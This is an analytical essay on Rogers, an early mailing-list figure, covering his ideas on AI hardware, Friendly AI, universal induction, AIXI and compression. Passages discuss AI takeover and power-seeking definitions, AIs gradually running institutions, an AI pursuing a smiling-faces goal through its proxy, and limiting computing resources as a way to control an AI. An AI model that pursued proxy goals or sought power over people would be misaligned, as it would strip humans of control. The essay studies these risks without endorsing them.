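In September 2001, list members discussed what such a machine would look like. Harvey Newstrom had suggested that AI would arrive sooner on open-source systems such as Linux than on Windows. Leitl scoffed that AI would need massively parallel hardware, with huge numbers of parts working at once, and would run no operating system. Rogers blamed economics for the lack of suitable machines. He said nobody made an operating system designed for general massive parallelism because it would run badly on ordinary single-processor computers. Manufacturers found it cheaper to "weakly glue together" many copies of existing hardware and slightly adjust existing software, which Rogers thought was bound to be inadequate.

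Leitl was right about the parallel hardware. But Newstrom's suggestion has also held up surprisingly well, since modern AI systems generally run under Linux on large groups of graphics chips and similar processors. Connecting many chips went much further than Rogers expected, partly because manufacturers developed much faster links between them.

### Friendly AI

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's answer to the problem of controlling AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. The aim was for the AI itself to want good outcomes, so that safety wouldn't depend on restraining it.

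Rogers addressed the same question in his earliest known SL4 message. Goertzel had passed on some of Hibbard's theses, including one that copying human emotions into powerful machines would be suicidal and that human happiness should reinforce their behaviour instead. Rogers agreed. He described emotions as built-in biases that give an animal goals, and thought they had evolved to make newborns interact with the world and start learning. In his view, a machine could take its goals from outside, and human happiness was a smarter choice because the results would be "less chaotic".

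They disagreed about how well such a machine would know the people it served. Hibbard expected it to know billions of them individually. Rogers suspected that limited resources would force it to store most people as small departures from a typical human. Hibbard replied that human brains had this limit but larger machine brains would not. If Rogers was right, the machine Hibbard proposed might serve unusual people badly, because it would mainly know the average person.

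Rogers may also have discussed Friendly AI more directly. In May 2004 an SL4 member called Metaqualia quoted a chat on the subject between Yudkowsky and someone named James. Sinderson had called Rogers "James" on the same list a month earlier, but the name is too common to show that this was Rogers.

James doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. Yudkowsky proposed starting with an invariant, a precisely stated property that the AI would provably keep each time it redesigned itself. James asked how to prove that the invariant would produce the right behaviour in all cases. Yudkowsky conceded that proof could cover only what the AI controlled almost completely, such as its own transistors, and that the hard part was finding an invariant that people would recognise as Friendly. He gave the example of a young AI that tries to produce smiling humans and does so by making people happy.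 Once it is powerful enough, the same goal leads it to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces.

The goal that Hibbard proposed and Rogers endorsed in 2002 is open to a serious objection. A machine needs some measurable sign of human happiness, and a powerful machine may find ways to produce that sign without making people happy.

James's question also remained open after the conversation. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky divided the project into four problems. The third was to translate a human intention into an invariant by a method that people can formally verify. The others were to specify invariants that a self-improving system can provably keep, to build a system that proves it keeps one, and to "intend something good". In the chat, both men admitted that they didn't yet properly understand the problem.

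### The LessWrong comments

In one of the undated LessWrong comments that are probably his, Rogers complains that people disagree about what counts as an "AI takeover". He writes that nearly everyone argues for a very good or a very bad outcome and neglects the fairly stable states in between that some risk models predict. One could imagine a world where AIs run most companies and ministries while people keep a veto they seldom dare to use.

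Others have tried to make the terms more precise. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* defines takeover-seeking as AIs actively trying to take over the world, and says its analysis also applies to milder forms of power-seeking. That definition concerns what the AIs are trying to do, but the world with the unused veto could come about without any AI trying to cause it. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, finds "scheming" unclear and thinks "gradual disempowerment" lumps several scenarios together. He prefers to discuss milestones, such as the automation of all AI research, and the time between them.

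Rogers's other, broader criticism is that researchers can't agree on a common set of basic assumptions about computation, grounded in physics, from which to derive their models of AI risk. He considers that alone enough reason to be sceptical of any particular model.

The best reply is that the case for serious risk doesn't need such a model. A chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger program without knowing how many operations it performs per move. *The Problem*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), cites recent progress in machine learning as a reason to think that AI more capable than any human could be near. Doubt about the individual models doesn't make the danger small, either, since they could underestimate it as well as overestimate it. Rogers's criticism has more force against precise claims about how fast an AI could improve or spread. The argument over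 the Internet, for example, depended on an assumption about how often the parts of an AI need to communicate.

Rogers also writes that he knows of AGI research programmes, working from first principles, that have made impressive theoretical advances "completely under the radar". He names none of them, so readers have only his word for it. But he adds that nobody can tell whether one of these programmes is three years ahead without seeing all the others.

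His example of a much longer lead, which he puts at more than ten years, is in his own field, computational discrete topology. He says it underlies every large system for analysing maps and networks, yet almost nothing has been published about it and the same few people design the core of each system. He doesn't count every performance gap as this kind of lead, and attributes the huge advantage of some commercial databases over free ones to better design.

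## What theory of machine intelligence did Rogers defend?

In the 2000s, Rogers treated intelligence as a single mathematical problem, prediction with limited memory. He thought the right tool for it was algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs.

### Complexity, universal induction and AIXI

The theory's basic measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list. Switching programming languages changes the figure by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

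No program can compute this measure for all data. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print.

Universal induction, Solomonoff's method of weighing every program that fits the data, gives a program *L* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of some data *x* is the total weight of the programs that produce it,

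*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−*L*(*p*)</sup>,

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Suppose only two programs fit the data "1947194719": a 100-bit program that outputs a 4 next and a 110-bit program that outputs an 8. The shorter program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the method puts the probability of a 4 at about 99.9%. If an 8 appears, the method discards the shorter program and uses the longer one to predict what follows. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that the predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities for any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

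Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, added decision theory to prediction so that an agent could choose its actions, and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. Before each action, it considers every program that might be generating those observations and rewards, weights each by 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

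AIXI can't be computed, so Hutter also defined AIXI*tl*, which is limited to programs of up to *l* bits, each with a time limit *t*. Its computing time per action is on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Even for programs of 100 bits (less than 13 bytes), 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program ran for only a single step.

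### One problem behind all intelligence

Rogers gave his fullest summary in November 2004, when Samantha Atkins asked the Extropians list for reading on the subject. He recommended the work of Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who both worked at the Swiss institute IDSIA. He argued that universal induction and decision theory together give a universal mathematical definition of intelligence, from which one can derive provably optimal predictors and decision makers. He said the pure version is intractable, mainly because of the induction, so general AI reduces to the old problem in theoretical computer science of finding a form of induction that a real machine can run.

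Part of this goes further than Hutter did. In his abstract, Hutter offers "strong arguments" that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment, and nine years later *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* still described AIXI as lacking a convincing notion of optimality. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak because an agent can meet it and still do badly in most environments. AIXI can even perform poorly forever if an unlucky choice of programming language gives too much weight to the wrong programs.

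Rogers also wrote that "all intelligent systems have to be a derivative system of this in some fashion". A proof that AIXI was optimal wouldn't establish this, because other systems could do well by other means. He was right in a loose sense, because universal induction covers every computable way of assigning probabilities, so any program that makes predictions corresponds to one of the possibilities it weighs. But this is equally true of a program that always predicts rain. To help anyone build an AI, the claim would have to identify what intelligent systems have in common and stupid ones lack.

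Rogers wanted one theory for a practical reason. In September 2003, some SL4 members thought there were many separate ways to build AI. Rogers compared them to car engineers, who know their field well but would struggle to design an aeroplane. In his analogy, a physicist who understands how to move matter through space can design either by changing the constraints. He thought AI researchers kept combining solutions to narrow problems and ended up with "flying car-boats".

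Rogers showed the same preference for a general mechanism in his reply to Hibbard the year before. Hibbard held that intelligent behaviour must be learned, not programmed. Rogers objected that this confuses intelligence with knowledge. He argued that a machine can learn only if it is already intelligent, so its ability to learn has to come from its design. In another message that year, he distinguished a "general intelligence engine" from the internal or external biases that give it goals. AIXI has a similar structure, since its reward comes from outside and its prediction machinery stays the same whatever earns the reward.

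By 2009 Rogers was using the theory to dismiss most of the field. Ryan Lanham had remarked on the P2P Research mailing list that Shane Legg, who had worked with Hutter, hardly cited mainstream AI researchers. Rogers (2009) replied in *is the mind a computer* that Legg had largely discarded classical AI and was among the first to base general AI on algorithmic information theory. He called mainstream AI "baseless" because it had no strong theoretical reason to work, and said that where it did work, it was usually a narrow case of the general model.

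Rogers compared AIXI to the Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that can run any program. Both reveal deep similarities between systems that look very different. The comparison is good, but it also shows how little such a model may help an engineer. A database designer can use the Turing machine to work out what is computable in principle, but not how to avoid reading a hundred blocks from disk.

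Rogers also got the history slightly wrong, dating the basic theory of universal induction to the late 1970s, while Hutter traces it to the 1960s. Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 and a proof that its predictions converge in 1978, which may explain Rogers's date.

Rogers's more important claim is that nobody had ever published a useful and tractable approximation. Hutter lists Lempel-Ziv compression, the basis of the ZIP format, and context tree weighting among the practical approximations to Kolmogorov complexity. Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the few bits before it, averaging over many possible rules and favouring simple ones. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) later used this method to build an approximation of AIXI. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. These are small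 games, so Rogers's claim holds if "useful" means strong enough for general AI, but not if it means useful at all.

### The exchange with Ben Goertzel

In early November 2002, Goertzel wrote to the AGI list that a general problem of intelligence exists but that solving it would take infinite computing resources. Rogers asked what infinite resources had to do with it.

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Any finite system will be better at some of these goals than at others. Rogers thought a well-designed system could tune itself to whatever problems it met regularly, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but replied that the problems any finite system can solve make up zero percent of those mathematics can express. He borrowed an image from Chaitin, who had compared the limits of proof to trying to prove a twenty-pound theorem with a ten-pound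 formal system.

Goertzel's mathematics is right, but it matters less than it seems to. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them. Nearly all possible data therefore has no pattern that a predictor could use. The problems people care about come from the small, orderly remainder, where a finite adaptive system can do well.

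Both men admired Hutter's work but doubted that anyone could use it directly. Goertzel's objection was practical. AIXI*tl* in effect tries every program up to a certain length before it picks one, and the "constant factors" in Hutter's theorem hide how much computation this search takes. He concluded that if intelligence means maximising some measure of behaviour, then building AGI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. Rogers wrote something close to this two years later.

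Rogers's own reservations are harder to assess. He found the work "subtly misleading" because it rested on unstated assumptions that he could "state for a fact" should be different, but he apologised that he was not at liberty to explain. Goertzel replied that this didn't make for a very interesting conversation.

Hutter's website reprints parts of the discussion, without names, under the title *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. In one excerpt, the writer claims that the tractability problem is less serious than Hutter's mathematics suggests. The resource requirement grows exponentially, but the writer estimates that the exponent can be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon, although the requirement "does hit a ramp sooner than later". Rogers made a similar point about exponents in 2003 and used the odd phrase "sooner than later" in 2004, but the excerpts come from several people,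 and these resemblances aren't enough to attribute the claim to him.

### What a small memory can predict

As early as December 2000, Rogers argued on Extropians that all finite-state machines are predictable. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. Examples include a traffic light and, strictly speaking, any real computer. John K Clark objected that the only way to find out whether a given program will stop before it runs out of memory may be to run it.

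Rogers (2000), in *Finite state machinery*, answered that he was talking about the machine's next step. He wrote that one can always predict that step and calculate the prediction's error rate using relatively little memory. This is more useful to know for the stock market.

Rogers acknowledged that this answers a different question from Clark's. A known error rate can still be high, and even small errors build up. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a hundred in a row right is only about 37%. That is a problem for Rogers's suggestion that people could almost certainly build an accurate predictor of the universe within a hundred years, though he admitted that the data for it was missing.

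In May 2001, Rogers wrote that a small enough predictor facing a complex enough problem provably can't do better than a coin toss, and in some cases does worse. That November, he attributed this to aliasing, in which a model treats different situations as the same one.

A simple example, which isn't his, shows how this can happen. In the stream 00110011..., the digit after a 0 alternates between 0 and 1, and so does the digit after a 1. Suppose a predictor remembers only the latest digit and what followed that digit last time, and predicts the same outcome again. Once it has seen what follows each digit, it is wrong every time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. A predictor that uses the last two digits soon makes no mistakes, because each pair is always followed by the same digit.

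With one more digit of memory, this predictor goes from always wrong to always right. Rogers made a similar but more general claim, that a linear increase in memory lets an intelligence handle an exponentially larger model with the same accuracy. If so, a "dumb-but-useful" AI and a superintelligent one may differ little in hardware, and developers could build a superintelligent one by accident. In October 2000, by contrast, he had expected fairly slow progress and proposed controlling an AI by limiting its computing resources.

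The mathematics in the message is too sketchy to support such a conclusion. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can be in, but a predictor that keeps a table of the last *n* binary digits needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, so each further digit of context doubles the memory it needs. In September 2003 Rogers wrote that the memory requirements of universal induction grow exponentially with the complexity of the system it models. The two statements are compatible only if a model can become much larger without becoming much more complex, which is true of very regular systems but not of systems in general.

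### The "1947" example

Rogers's most concrete explanation of how memory limits what a machine can learn came in September 2003. *Pattern representation and Solomonoff* (Rogers, 2003) describes a hypothetical stream that repeats "1947" a thousand times, then another random group of four digits a thousand times, and so on through a thousand groups before starting again from "1947". One full cycle is 4 million characters.

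He compared three ways of storing it, assuming a reference takes as much memory as a character. The first stores the characters as they come and needs 4 million units per cycle.

The second stores each group once and records a reference to it each time it appears. That takes about a million references, plus the overhead of keeping the groups.

The third also looks for patterns among the references, and among the references to those. It might define one symbol as "1947" twice, another as that symbol twice, and so on. Nine doublings give a symbol for 512 repeats, and adding some of the smaller symbols makes a thousand. Each group then takes about 29 units instead of a thousand references, so the whole cycle takes about 29,000 before overhead.

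Suppose the machine has room for 3 million units. With the first scheme, it fills its memory three-quarters of the way through the cycle, before the stream repeats, so the order of the groups looks random. With the second, it has room for almost three cycles and can detect the repetition. With the third, it detects the repetition with nearly all its memory free, and can then store each further cycle as a single reference.

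Rogers called this behaviour convergence, meaning that the memory needed per character falls as the machine processes more of a pattern. A more efficient scheme saves space and can also find patterns that a less efficient one never will, however long it runs. This is the strongest part of his theory because it explains why compression might matter to intelligence without relying on AIXI.

The example is ideal for the third scheme, though. Rogers acknowledged that this scheme would perform worst of the three on truly random data, because it would do a lot of bookkeeping without saving anything. He also suspected that he had got its overhead formula wrong, which he blamed on the late hour. The formula matters because on realistic data, where patterns are irregular and overlap, the overhead could cancel out all of the scheme's savings.

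Rogers said the second scheme was in the computer science literature, while the third existed only in the mathematics of algorithmic information theory "(and my code base)". This overlooks Sequitur, a compression algorithm that Craig Nevill-Manning and Ian Witten published in 1997. Sequitur replaces any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, then treats the new symbols like the old ones, so it builds references to references. It also never keeps the same pair in two places, much as Rogers said his data structure would contain almost no duplicate patterns.

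So the general idea was already in print. Rogers may still have had a better version, since he said he had devised three or four algorithms of this kind, one of which came very close to the optimum. An AGI list member who signed as Shane had recommended *Text Compression*, a textbook Witten co-wrote, in a discussion of pattern induction that Rogers also joined. Shane added that the prize for "an amazingly powerful and practical system" was still unclaimed.

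### Rogers's own program

Six days before the "1947" message, Rogers wrote on SL4 that he more or less had such a system. He had been working on the problem for years and had just moved the program from Python to C++, a language that gives the programmer closer control of memory. On a 533 MHz Apple computer, the new version ran at least a thousand times faster and used a tenth of the memory.

Rogers reported that with the extra room, the program converged on essentially every collection of data where it should, including English text, at a level "definitely comparable to human capability". He said its performance was close to the theoretical limit and that "the hard part is mostly done now".

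Rogers published neither the program nor any measurements. Even the compressed size of one well-known book would have let readers compare the program with existing software. It is also unclear how he knew that he was near the limit, since nobody knows the shortest description of English text and no general method can find it. With artificial data such as the "1947" stream, the programmer knows the rule behind it and can work out roughly how short a description should be. The comparison with people is equally vague, because compressing text well is only one of the things people can do.

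His message of November 2004 makes the claim look weaker. In it he described tractable induction as a long-standing problem with no useful solution in the literature, and he didn't say he had one. He may have been keeping quiet about unpublished work, as he had with Goertzel, or the program may have performed worse than he had hoped on larger tests.

### Language models and universal induction

Modern language models are the best test so far of the idea that general AI reduces to induction. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next piece of text, and a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that comes next, an ideal code can store that word in log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Training reduces the average number of bits, so these systems owe much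 of their general ability to better induction, roughly as one would expect from Rogers's argument.

They resemble universal induction only loosely. Solomonoff's method weighs every program, with no limit on how long each one runs. Training produces one set of values for a network that does a limited amount of computation for each word. It may tend to find simple patterns first, but it doesn't apply the 2<sup>−*L*</sup> rule.

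How engineers developed these models also counts against Rogers's dismissal of mainstream AI. The research he called baseless included neural networks, which improved largely through experiment, more data and more computing power. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded the year after Rogers's post, also became known for its work with neural networks. Algorithmic information theory helps explain why prediction can make a machine so capable, but engineers didn't need to derive these models from AIXI to build them.

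Researchers haven't agreed on one definition of intelligence either. Bennett (2025) lists several, including human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, which he finds intuitive but hard to quantify. Another is Legg and Hutter's, which defines intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet's definition derives from theirs and stresses how well a system generalises and learns new skills.
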